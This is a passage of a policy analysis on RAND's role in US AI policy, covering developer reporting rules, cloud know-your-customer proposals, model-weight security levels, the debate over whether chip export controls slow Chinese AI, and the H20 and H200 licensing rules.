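Cruz objected partly to RAND's connections. He wrote that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, and that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023, before Cruz wrote. Cruz also argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect powerful, established AI companies.

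The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gave a similar account. It reported that Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, had hired Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of that group's work, and the foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan later helped design the chip export controls. He told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

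These connections show less about RAND than critics suggest. Buchanan came from Georgetown University, and Matheny left the White House four months before the first chip controls and 16 months before the executive order. Alstott had also worked in the White House on technology competition and national security before joining RAND. Matheny and Alstott probably knew some of the officials who drafted the order, which may be why the White House turned to RAND. But RAND also runs four research centres for the federal government, and officials regularly ask it for help.

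Cruz had better evidence for the size of RAND's role than for its motive. RAND's funding and Matheny's position at Anthropic were good reasons to ask questions, but neither shows that a donor or company changed what RAND recommended. The Examiner similarly conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them. The reporting requirement also applied to the companies Cruz thought it would protect. BIS estimated that at most 15 well-resourced technology companies exceeded the thresholds, and no others did, so a small start-up would have had nothing to report. Smaller companies might have had to report later, as compute became cheaper, unless the department raised the thresholds.

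The private drafting is a better reason for concern. Anyone can read and object to testimony or a public comment, but the public learned about RAND's drafts only after Biden had signed the order.

### The proposed rule on reports by AI developers

BIS began to carry out section 4.2 on 26 January 2024 with a compulsory survey of leading AI companies. In September it proposed a permanent system, under which companies would notify BIS every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations or a computing cluster above a set size. They would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions about the model's security, ownership and safety tests.

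The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not cite RAND in the proposal. The footnotes refer to companies such as Nvidia, IBM and Northrop Grumman, and to the research group Epoch for a count of large models. Matheny and Alstott had stressed the misuse and theft of dangerous models, but BIS's main reason for wanting the reports was that the government needed to know whether American defence manufacturers could obtain reliable models and use them safely. That argument suited the Defense Production Act, which exists to keep industry ready to supply the military.

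BIS kept the training threshold because the order had already set it. But it proposed raising the minimum connection speed between machines in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. If RAND influenced this rule, it did so through the order. BIS then added the details of the reporting system.

RAND does not appear to have commented on the proposal, although the government's file of responses may contain a RAND comment that has gone unnoticed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that had worked on location verification, did comment. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended letting individual employees and outside parties send reports voluntarily. A comment like this is useful for tracing influence because it names a specific change that BIS could have accepted or rejected.

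As far as the public record shows, BIS never issued a final rule for the reporting scheme. The comment period ended in October 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The January 2024 survey therefore seems to be the only part of the scheme that BIS put into practice.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Biden's order was quite different, because it required companies to send information about their models rather than the models themselves. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) nevertheless compares the two closely.

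That makes the 2026 arrangement look a little more like Alstott's independent assessment, though it includes no power to stop a release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as a retreat from a brief interest in licensing. Despite this resemblance to Alstott's proposal, no evidence links RAND to the 2026 order.

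### The proposed rule on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and find out whether those customers were using US data centres to train AI models (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024).

In 2023, Matheny had called for the government to require similar checks through its own contracts with cloud companies. The companies would have had to screen every customer, American or foreign, before the customer trained a large model. The department instead proposed a regulation that applied to all US cloud providers but covered only foreign customers.

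The identity checks also have an older source, an order Trump issued on 19 January 2021, more than two years before Matheny's testimony. It directed the department to write rules on cloud accounts because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order added the reports on foreign training runs, with the same default threshold of 10^26 operations. RAND may have influenced that addition, since RAND staff helped with the part of the order that contains it, but it is unclear from the available accounts who proposed it.

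As with the reporting rule, RAND is not known to have commented. The comment period ended on 29 April 2024. That day, Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that they expected final rules before the end of the year. The department seems not to have issued any. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction on AI training, but the identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order.

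A small part of the idea reached a binding rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's short-lived *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule added a new warning sign for companies selling cloud computing. They were to take extra care if a customer with headquarters or a parent company in certain destinations wanted to train a model large enough for its weights to need an export licence.

### "Securing AI Model Weights" and the diffusion framework

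The framework's security conditions are the most likely place for RAND's published research to have shaped an export rule. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, after an interim version the year before. Alstott was an author of both, and Matheny was an author of the interim version. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They then defined five security levels, with recommended protections for each:

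- **Security level 1** should stop amateurs.
- **Security level 2** should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **Security level 3** should stop organised criminal groups and most dishonest employees.
- **Security level 4** should stop the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- **Security level 5** should have a reasonable chance of stopping those agencies when the theft is a top priority.

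A developer can use the levels to decide how much protection a model needs. A company worried only about criminals could aim for level 3, while one whose model would be valuable to a foreign military would need level 5, which costs much more.

The following January, BIS set the framework's security conditions for validated end users and for stored weights. The conditions on weights can reasonably be said to have drawn on RAND research in a broad sense, because RAND had just described the threats and defences in detail. It is not established that BIS took any particular condition from the report or aimed for one of its five levels. Guards, staff vetting and outside audits are ordinary features of a secure data centre, and BIS relied on the government's existing standards for cloud services. When it introduced the framework, BIS cited assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and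 the Department of Homeland Security to describe the dangers of advanced AI.

The framework's threshold for controlled weights, 10^26 operations, adds little to the case for RAND's influence. The number had been in US policy since the executive order, so BIS did not need to go back to RAND for it.

No company had to meet the security conditions, because the repeal came before the May 2025 deadline. Three of the paragraphs on security had a later deadline of January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025).

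The five levels have outlasted the rule. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for data centres at the highest level, credits the term to RAND's 2024 report by name. The reporting proposal has no such direct citation, although the standard is not a Commerce Department rule. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the method to the know-how behind AI systems, listing 44 ways it might leak and setting out another five levels of protection. This know-how is harder to guard than model weights, because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

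## Whether chip controls slow Chinese AI: RAND's arguments from DeepSeek onwards

RAND researchers broadly agree that chip controls raise China's costs and delay its progress in AI, but cannot permanently prevent it from gaining a capability. They disagree about how much the delay matters. Lennart Heim and his co-authors argued that the controls protect a large American lead in total compute, even when individual Chinese models catch up. Tobias Sytsma's economic model suggests that controls weaken as AI gets cheaper, even if the rules stay the same. In a February 2026 study, RAND researchers warned that strict controls can also damage American companies.

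### Why DeepSeek was a poor test of the controls

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek offered R1 at 4% of the cost of OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Technology shares fell, and some commentators concluded that US export controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips.

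Heim replied within days in "The Rise of DeepSeek". According to Longterm Wiki's *The Rise of DeepSeek*, RAND published the piece under his name on 28 January 2025, but the newsletter ChinaTalk credits it to Heim and Sihao Huang. Heim and Huang thought DeepSeek's progress was real but noted that the company's cost figure covered only the final training run, not staff, data, infrastructure or earlier experiments.

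Heim and Huang first argued that real restrictions began in October 2023, when Nvidia could no longer sell H800s to China. For DeepSeek's purposes, the H800 was about as good as the H100, and DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s. V3 appeared only 14 months after the H800 sales ended.

Gregory Allen gave a similar account in testimony to Congress. Former officials told him that the government had understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over that year, though nobody outside the company knows how much came from the H800 and A800 chips.

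Heim and Ashley Lin, a RAND fellow, argued in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published a week after the first piece, that if BIS had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. Epoch AI puts V3's training at 3.4 × 10^24 operations, from which one can estimate that, at 40% of full speed, 2,000 H800s would finish in about 50 days and 2,000 H20s in about 11 months.

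The dates show that V3 was a poor test of the controls, but not that better controls would have stopped DeepSeek. It could have waited the 11 months or bought 13,400 H20s instead of 2,000, and either would have been only an inconvenience for a company with its resources.

Heim and Huang's second argument was that hardware controls take time to work. A data centre keeps running after the government bans the chips inside it. In early 2025 Chinese companies were still using clusters of tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building clusters of hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected Chinese companies to run into difficulty when they had to replace or expand their clusters, especially if the next models needed 100,000 chips.

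This argument was reasonable in January 2025, but it could also explain away almost any evidence against the controls. It is less persuasive in December 2026, more than three years after October 2023. The evidence is still unclear because Washington has tightened and loosened its limits on the H20 and H200 several times, so Chinese developers have never faced one set of restrictions long enough to show its effect.

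### Who gains when training gets cheaper

DeepSeek's low costs looked less surprising given how quickly AI costs had already been falling. Lin and Heim reported that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years, a total reduction of about 262,000-fold. Hardware performance per dollar also doubled every two years. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given capability by about three-quarters each year.

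Their example fits that rate. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell more than 200-fold in four years, halving roughly every six months.

According to Heim and Huang, these savings have two effects. The access effect lets a company with few chips do something that used to need many, and the performance effect lets a company with many chips build something better. If a new method halves the compute a task requires, a company with 2,000 chips can do the work of 4,000 and one with 200,000 can do the work of 400,000, so the larger company still has 100 times as much effective compute.

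The performance effect depends on the larger company learning the method. DeepSeek made this easy by publishing its weights and describing its techniques in detail, so American companies, which publish much less themselves, could copy whatever they had not already discovered. Heim and Huang also pointed out that the leading American companies keep some of their best capabilities private, so a comparison of public models may understate their lead.

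Lin and Heim gave three replies to the claim that scarcity had made DeepSeek more inventive:

- Every AI company tries to save compute, including those with plenty of chips.
- A company short of chips can run fewer experiments, so it makes fewer discoveries. If scarcity were an advantage, one would expect start-ups with little compute to lead the field.
- DeepSeek had not been short of chips for long. It ran a cluster of 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s that it had bought before the restrictions, and trained V3 on H800s.

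The comparison with start-ups is the weakest of these, because start-ups usually lack money and staff as well as chips. A fairer test would compare two well-funded laboratories that differed only in their number of chips. The argument about experiments is better, because Heim and Huang suspected that DeepSeek had needed a lot of compute for the trial and error that led to its more efficient methods.

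Their colleagues Carter Price and Brien Alkire had a different emphasis. According to a RAND newsletter, they thought US limits on chips had pushed companies such as DeepSeek to optimise, which made their models cheaper to train and run. This is close to the Brookings argument, although Price and Alkire also thought the competition was far from over.

Both accounts could be true. A chip shortage may have led DeepSeek to find efficient methods sooner and still have left it worse off than it would have been with more chips. Deciding whether the controls backfired requires comparing the size of these two effects, and none of these authors measured either one.

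DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips". Both RAND pieces rely on this remark, which is useful evidence because Liang knew what DeepSeek could not buy. Heim and Huang also quote him as saying that DeepSeek needed four times the compute to match the best results elsewhere. This supports their argument less directly, because he got the figure by multiplying a twofold gap in training efficiency by a twofold gap in data efficiency. He was therefore describing worse methods and data, a gap that chip controls make harder to overcome but do not obviously cause.

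Lin and Heim wanted tighter controls that took effect sooner. They cited the American export ban on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. News of the planned ban emerged in July 2024, but it did not take effect until December, and Chinese companies stockpiled the memory in the meantime. Lin and Heim also asked for more money and technical staff for BIS.

### Total compute and the best single model

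Heim's most ambitious argument came in an essay for ChinaTalk in April 2025, which RAND republished in May as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He predicted that China would probably match American models that year, and told policymakers not to panic when it did. In his view, the important comparison was the total compute available in each country, where he gave the United States roughly a tenfold lead. (A chart in the essay shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of about 6.4.)

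He compared AI chips to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a product as good as any from a competitor with ten, but it cannot make as many units, develop as many new products at once, or spread its fixed costs as widely.

For example, suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to run finished models for customers. At 70%, the United States would have 3 million left for research and training, and China would have 300,000. Each country could put 100,000 into one leading model. That would take a third of China's remaining compute and about 3% of America's, so the United States could support many more companies and experiments at once.

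Heim expected the economic effects to be larger still. He compared AI systems to remote employees whose number depends on the supply of chips. A country with ten times the compute could put ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself, and the gains would pay for more chips. He also thought a country short of compute would struggle to sell AI services abroad.

In this argument, the burden of export controls grows over time. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with a larger electricity bill and a harder engineering problem. He also acknowledged that the controls had failed in places. In the largest failure, TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through another company, enough for around 1 million H100-equivalents, which was far more than any estimate of smuggled chips at the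 time.

By this argument, a country can be well behind in chips but close behind in its best model. For example, Epoch estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 operations, while xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, roughly 120 times as much. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative. On Epoch's index of model capabilities, Kimi scored 145 and Grok 147.

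Heim's use of total compute to measure success has some difficulties, however, because BIS justifies the controls by their effect on military AI, and an army may need only one good model and enough chips to run it for a few thousand people. Heim and Huang had recognised this in a note to their January piece. They thought a compute shortage could seriously hinder uses that run models on a huge scale, such as mass surveillance, but would have less effect on uses by a single person.

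Chinese developers can also get around part of the shortage by publishing their models' weights. Foreign customers can then run the models on their own chips, some of which will be American, whereas a developer that sells access has to supply the chips itself. China can therefore spread its models abroad with less compute than Heim's argument implies, though it will earn less from them.

Brookings attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. It reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend slightly more than $53 billion over three years. China would probably have less AI compute than the United States even if Nvidia could sell it any chip. Heim would need to know how much less before attributing the gap to the controls.

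### How far behind Chinese models are

Heim's forecast for 2025 was right by one well-known measure and wrong by another. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, and the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. By that account, R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, two months before Heim made his prediction.

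Epoch, by contrast, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and never by less than four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index in November 2025, while the leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek that autumn and winter scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had already scored almost 147 in April. The margins of error are several points wide, but these scores do not suggest parity.

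Estimates for 2026 vary at least as much. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who had measured an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, also announced a record low.

Two further figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which revised its index in late October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave the scores for Moonshot's newest model from before the revision, and the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, gave the revised scores.

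| Date | Reported by | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Business Today | None, briefly |
| March 2026 | Business Today | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | ChinaTechNews | 6% |
| Early October 2026 | China Daily | About 3% |
| 23 October 2026, older index | Willison | 58 to 55, or 5% |
| December 2026, revised index | 祁 | 65 to 47, or 28% |

The last two rows are for the same Chinese model, six weeks apart. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By December it was in 12th place, and American companies held nearly all of the places above it. The American laboratories had released stronger models in the meantime, including Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its test, adding harder reasoning problems, realistic software and science tasks, and more questions that it keeps private. Kimi's score fell by eight points because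 of the new test.

祁 thinks the revised index is fairer because it measures whether a model can work for a long time on difficult engineering and scientific problems. Earlier research supports this. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes unintentionally, so the small gaps reported in mid-2026 may have understated how far behind the Chinese models were.

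A gap in months is easier to interpret than a percentage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. When the leading models are improving quickly, a three-month lag can mean a large difference in scores. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

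All of these lags are much shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If China has a tenth of America's compute and devotes the same share to its best model, its algorithms have to be ten times as efficient to produce an equal result. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a tenfold gain would take about 27 months. With Heim's other ratio, 6.4, it would take 21. One would expect shorter lags if Chinese companies concentrate their chips on a few leading models, as Heim argued, and borrow heavily from American research.

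Some of that borrowing may be illicit. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published in July just after Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 model came out, noted that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Smuggled Nvidia chips may also have helped. If so, Chinese scores partly reflect access to American models and hardware, and do not measure what China can do under working controls.

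The wider American lead in late 2026 fits Heim's view that a Chinese catch-up would not be permanent, but it is weak evidence that the controls caused the change. 祁 mentions compute, distillation and engineering efficiency, but emphasizes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. American companies are also trying to stop others from copying their models. A shortage of compute could make it harder to use AI for research, which would support Heim, but the scores do not show how much each cause contributed.

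### Sytsma's model of falling costs

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a peer-reviewed research report that RAND published on 3 August 2026, deals with a different danger from the one Heim wrote about. A government may want to keep a capability, such as help with designing biological weapons, away from anyone it does not trust. Being ahead is not enough, because a group with an older model could still do great harm. Sytsma set out an economic model of how long a government can keep such a capability from spreading.

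In the model, an actor has a reason to acquire a capability when its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown that a capability is possible, the cost for everyone else tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors therefore want it at the lower cost.

The government, or group of governments, will tolerate access by some of these actors and has to stop the others. Its enforcement burden depends on how many more actors want the capability than it will tolerate. Sytsma asks whether this burden eventually outgrows what the regime can sustain.

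According to Sytsma, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. The steps of the model suggest the following conditions:

1. The cost of the capability keeps falling.
2. The number of actors who want it grows beyond the number that the regime will tolerate.
3. Stopping the rest takes more money, staff or political effort than the regime can keep up.

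On this reading, governments have little influence over the first condition, because progress in hardware and algorithms comes from companies and researchers around the world. They can affect the second by making the capability more expensive to acquire, for example with export controls or rules on cloud access. They can affect the third by finding cheaper ways to enforce the rules.

A simple case shows why higher costs buy only time. Suppose that a capability costs $100 million in 2026, that the cost halves every year, and that export controls multiply it by four:

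| Year | Cost without controls | Cost with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100 million | $400 million |
| 2027 | $50 million | $200 million |
| 2028 | $25 million | $100 million |
| 2029 | $12.5 million | $50 million |
| 2030 | $6.25 million | $25 million |

A group to which the capability is worth $25 million would reach its limit in 2028 without controls and in 2030 with them. The controls have bought two years. The general formula is:

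delay = time for the cost to halve × log₂(increase in cost)

A fourfold increase in cost takes two halvings to undo, so if the cost halves every year, the delay is two years. An eightfold increase would cause a three-year delay, and a ten-year delay would require a 1,024-fold increase. Faster progress shortens the delay. At the rate implied by Lin and Heim's figures, one halving every six months, a fourfold increase would cause a delay of only one year.

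The controls make no difference to some actors. In 2026, a government that valued the capability at $1 billion would pay either price, and a gang that valued it at $1 million could afford neither. The controls would change the decision that year only for actors that valued the capability at between $100 million and $400 million. Sytsma likewise concludes that such tools matter for actors near the point where acquisition becomes worthwhile.

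China is probably not one of these actors, because its government and largest companies value advanced AI too highly to give it up over a fourfold increase in cost. The model therefore gives little reason to think that chip controls will keep any particular capability from China for long. It is less informative about Heim's main concern, which is how much AI China could afford to use once it had the capability.

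Enforcement can extend the delay if its costs grow slowly. Suppose 20 actors want a capability this year, the regime tolerates 10, and the number who want it doubles every year. The regime would have to stop 10 actors now, 30 next year, 70 the year after and 150 the year after that. If watching each actor costs $1 million a year, a $100 million annual budget falls short in the fourth year. If that cost also halves every year, the annual bill never reaches $20 million.

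Sytsma's advice on enforcement is consistent with the case for automated location checks, since checking another thousand chips from a server costs much less than sending an inspector to them. But the saving depends on the checks being hard to defeat, and they can't restrict a capability that now needs so little compute that it can run on chips the controls don't cover.

Sytsma recommends using the extra time to protect the barriers that keep a capability from causing harm. A model can help someone design a pathogen, but that person still needs laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the model is widely available. This supports measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders, which Jeff Alstott had recommended in 2023. Heim and Huang had drawn a similar conclusion from DeepSeek's success, writing that controls provide "valuable time" and that governments also need to prepare society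 for capabilities that will spread anyway.

The framework is deliberately simplified. It shows which quantities matter, but working out how many years the controls have delayed China would require estimates of how much they raise costs and how quickly costs fall. Costs may not fall steadily. A capability might stay expensive for years and then become cheap after one discovery or one theft of model weights, leaving a government much less time than it had planned for.

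### The February 2026 warning about American industry

Another RAND study examined the agencies that run the controls. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), the study is dated 17 February 2026 and its main warning is that strict controls could hollow out the US defence industry and send partners to Chinese suppliers, because the United States no longer has a technological monopoly in AI or drones.

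ChatGPT wrote a longer summary, *RAND’s message is bracing*, published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, so the details deserve some caution. The summary describes how the damage might build up. A control costs American companies sales, leaving less money for research. Foreign customers redesign their products to avoid American parts. Allies buy from China, whose companies then earn more and improve faster. Washington may respond to its smaller lead with stricter controls, which restart the cycle that the study called a "death spiral".

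By this account, the RAND researchers treated export controls as a system that must balance security against the health of American industry. They examined how the Commerce, Defense and State Departments share the work, and proposed reforms using DOTmLPF, a Pentagon checklist that covers doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership, personnel and facilities. Their evidence on business included lost sales, lower forecasts and companies' stated concerns.

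The researchers found that disputes between the departments delayed licences, that responsibilities overlapped, and that new rules arrived after the technology had moved on. BIS had too few people and too little money. The Defense Department's export control office needed to better understand how companies build AI. They recommended forecasting 3 to 10 years ahead, dividing work more clearly, making rules quicker to change, and regularly measuring whether the controls work.

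They also suggested looking beyond hardware to training data. The software that flies an autonomous drone often runs on chips well below the limits in 3A090. Its training data may be easier to control if it comes from activities such as flying without satellite navigation or dodging fire, because few civilian companies need such data. The researchers presented this as an idea for the future. An agency would first have to define military training data and then find a way to tell whether a developer had used it.

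The warning about industry is more convincing for drones than for data-centre chips. According to CNAS, American AI companies could not get enough chips in 2026, so Nvidia could probably have sold at home much of what the controls kept from China, and in that case would have lost little revenue. This would change if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese chipmakers used a protected home market to become serious competitors abroad. Company statements are also doubtful evidence of harm, as Jimmy Goodrich had argued in the diffusion debate.

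Six months after the study, the government took a similar view of drones. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) reports that on 13 August BIS removed some export requirements on commercial drones, after the administration concluded that the requirements hurt American competitiveness and did little for security. The White House imposed tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones the same day. The similarity is only weak evidence that RAND influenced the decision, since drone makers had strong reasons to make the same argument.

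### What data would settle the disagreement

Sytsma, the February researchers, and Heim and his co-authors all expected controls to leak. They agreed that a government should not rely on controls alone and that enforcement needs more capacity. Heim and the February researchers both said BIS was too slow and badly under-resourced. Both wanted it to close gaps faster, and the February researchers also wanted it to remove rules that did more harm than good.

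Heim and Sytsma differ mainly because they care about different kinds of advantage. Suppose the compute needed to run today's best model halves every year and China has a tenth of America's compute. In a little over three years, China could run as many copies of that model as America can today. By then America might have ten times as many copies of a better model. That would still be a lead in Heim's sense, but it would not reassure someone worried about a weapon that today's model can help build.

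Better data could still narrow the disagreement. The most useful figure for testing Heim's argument would be China's share of the world's AI compute each year, with separate estimates for imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips. A falling share would support the claim that controls hold China back, but only if Chinese companies had the money to buy more chips. Researchers could check this by looking at whether those companies left orders unfilled, limited customers' use or charged more when chips were scarce.

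Using Sytsma's model requires knowing the cost of reproducing particular dangerous capabilities over time, how much controls add to that cost, and the cost of each enforcement case. Testing the February warning requires evidence on what Nvidia did with the chips it could not sell to China, whether its research spending fell, and whether foreign customers who lost access bought Chinese chips instead. To compare model quality, researchers would have to give the same private test to American and Chinese models for several years, because revising a test can change the measured gap by more than a year of progress does.

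Washington's repeated policy changes offer a rough test of whether the controls matter. If they do, Chinese developers should train larger models, or run them more cheaply, some months after Washington eases the controls, and struggle after it tightens them. To check this, researchers would need to know how much compute went into each model, which developers increasingly don't disclose. Epoch has no compute figure for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, or for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the American models that it trailed.

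## Selling or renting chips to China: the H20, the H200 and the remote access rule

In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, allowed the sales again, and then approved the much faster H200. A RAND commentary in August 2025 proposed that Chinese companies rent access to American chips but never own them. Many already rented access through data centres in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted renting too, so both H200 sales to China and large rentals from foreign data centres required case-by-case licences.

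### The H20 decisions of 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just under the limits in 3A090, so BIS could not use its existing control list to stop the sales. In April 2025 the US government instead told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion because it had stock and purchase commitments for a chip that few customers elsewhere wanted.

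In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD each agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump first asked for 20% and accepted less after negotiating with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reported that experts in law, economics and national security reacted to the deal with disbelief. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The deal also weakened the official reason for the controls, because a payment to the Treasury did not reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security.

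Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the U.S. government's 15% would have come to about $7.5 million.

### Why memory speed matters for running models

The April restriction covered memory speed because total processing performance (TPP) is a poor measure of how well a chip runs a finished model. A chatbot writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, it can read them 57 times a second, so one user gets at most 57 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

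The table applies this calculation to the manufacturers' published memory speeds, and adds the limits that BIS set in January 2026.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 69 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 86 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 114 |
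| January 2026 limits | under 21,000 | under 6,500 | – |

By this measure the H20 beats the H100, even though the H100 has 6.7 times its TPP. The H20's advantage disappears when a company serves many people at once. The chip can then read each weight once and use it for every user, so adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading of weights. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, one token takes about 140 billion operations. An H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and 2,100 tokens per second in total, and an H200 at about 200 users and 14,000 tokens per second. Real chips do worse because they also store and read each user's conversation.

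The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Chinese companies that switched from the H20 to the H200 would therefore gain most in training models and in serving many customers cheaply. They would gain much less speed in generating a single answer.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into practice with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it filed on 13 January and which took effect two days later. The rule moved applications for chips below both limits in the table from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is so close to the 21,000 TPP limit that BIS probably chose the limit to fit it.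 The B200 exceeds both limits.

For each product, BIS capped a company's shipments to China at half the total processing performance (TPP) it has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China. Nvidia could not sell China a chip designed only for that market, as it did with the H20, because the chip would have no American sales and its cap would be zero.

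The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, and will not use factory capacity that could have made equal or better chips for Americans. A strict reading of these conditions might rule out most sales, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and CNAS found that American AI companies could not get enough chips in 2026. Whether sales can go ahead therefore depends largely on how much proof BIS asks for.

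Before each shipment is exported, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample of the chips within the country. The test guards against a seller who understates a chip's performance, but it does not show who uses the chip afterwards. To find that out, BIS relies on the buyer to screen its customers and on a list of any remote users connected to China, Russia and six other places. Military users are not allowed remote access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them.

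The rule treats Chinese companies more leniently at home than abroad. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Beijing gets case-by-case review. If it wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS presumes denial.

The 25% payment Trump announced with the H200 decision comes from a proclamation he signed on 14 January, not from the BIS rule (White House, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). The proclamation puts a tariff on a narrow group of imported chips that are not intended for use in the United States (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026).

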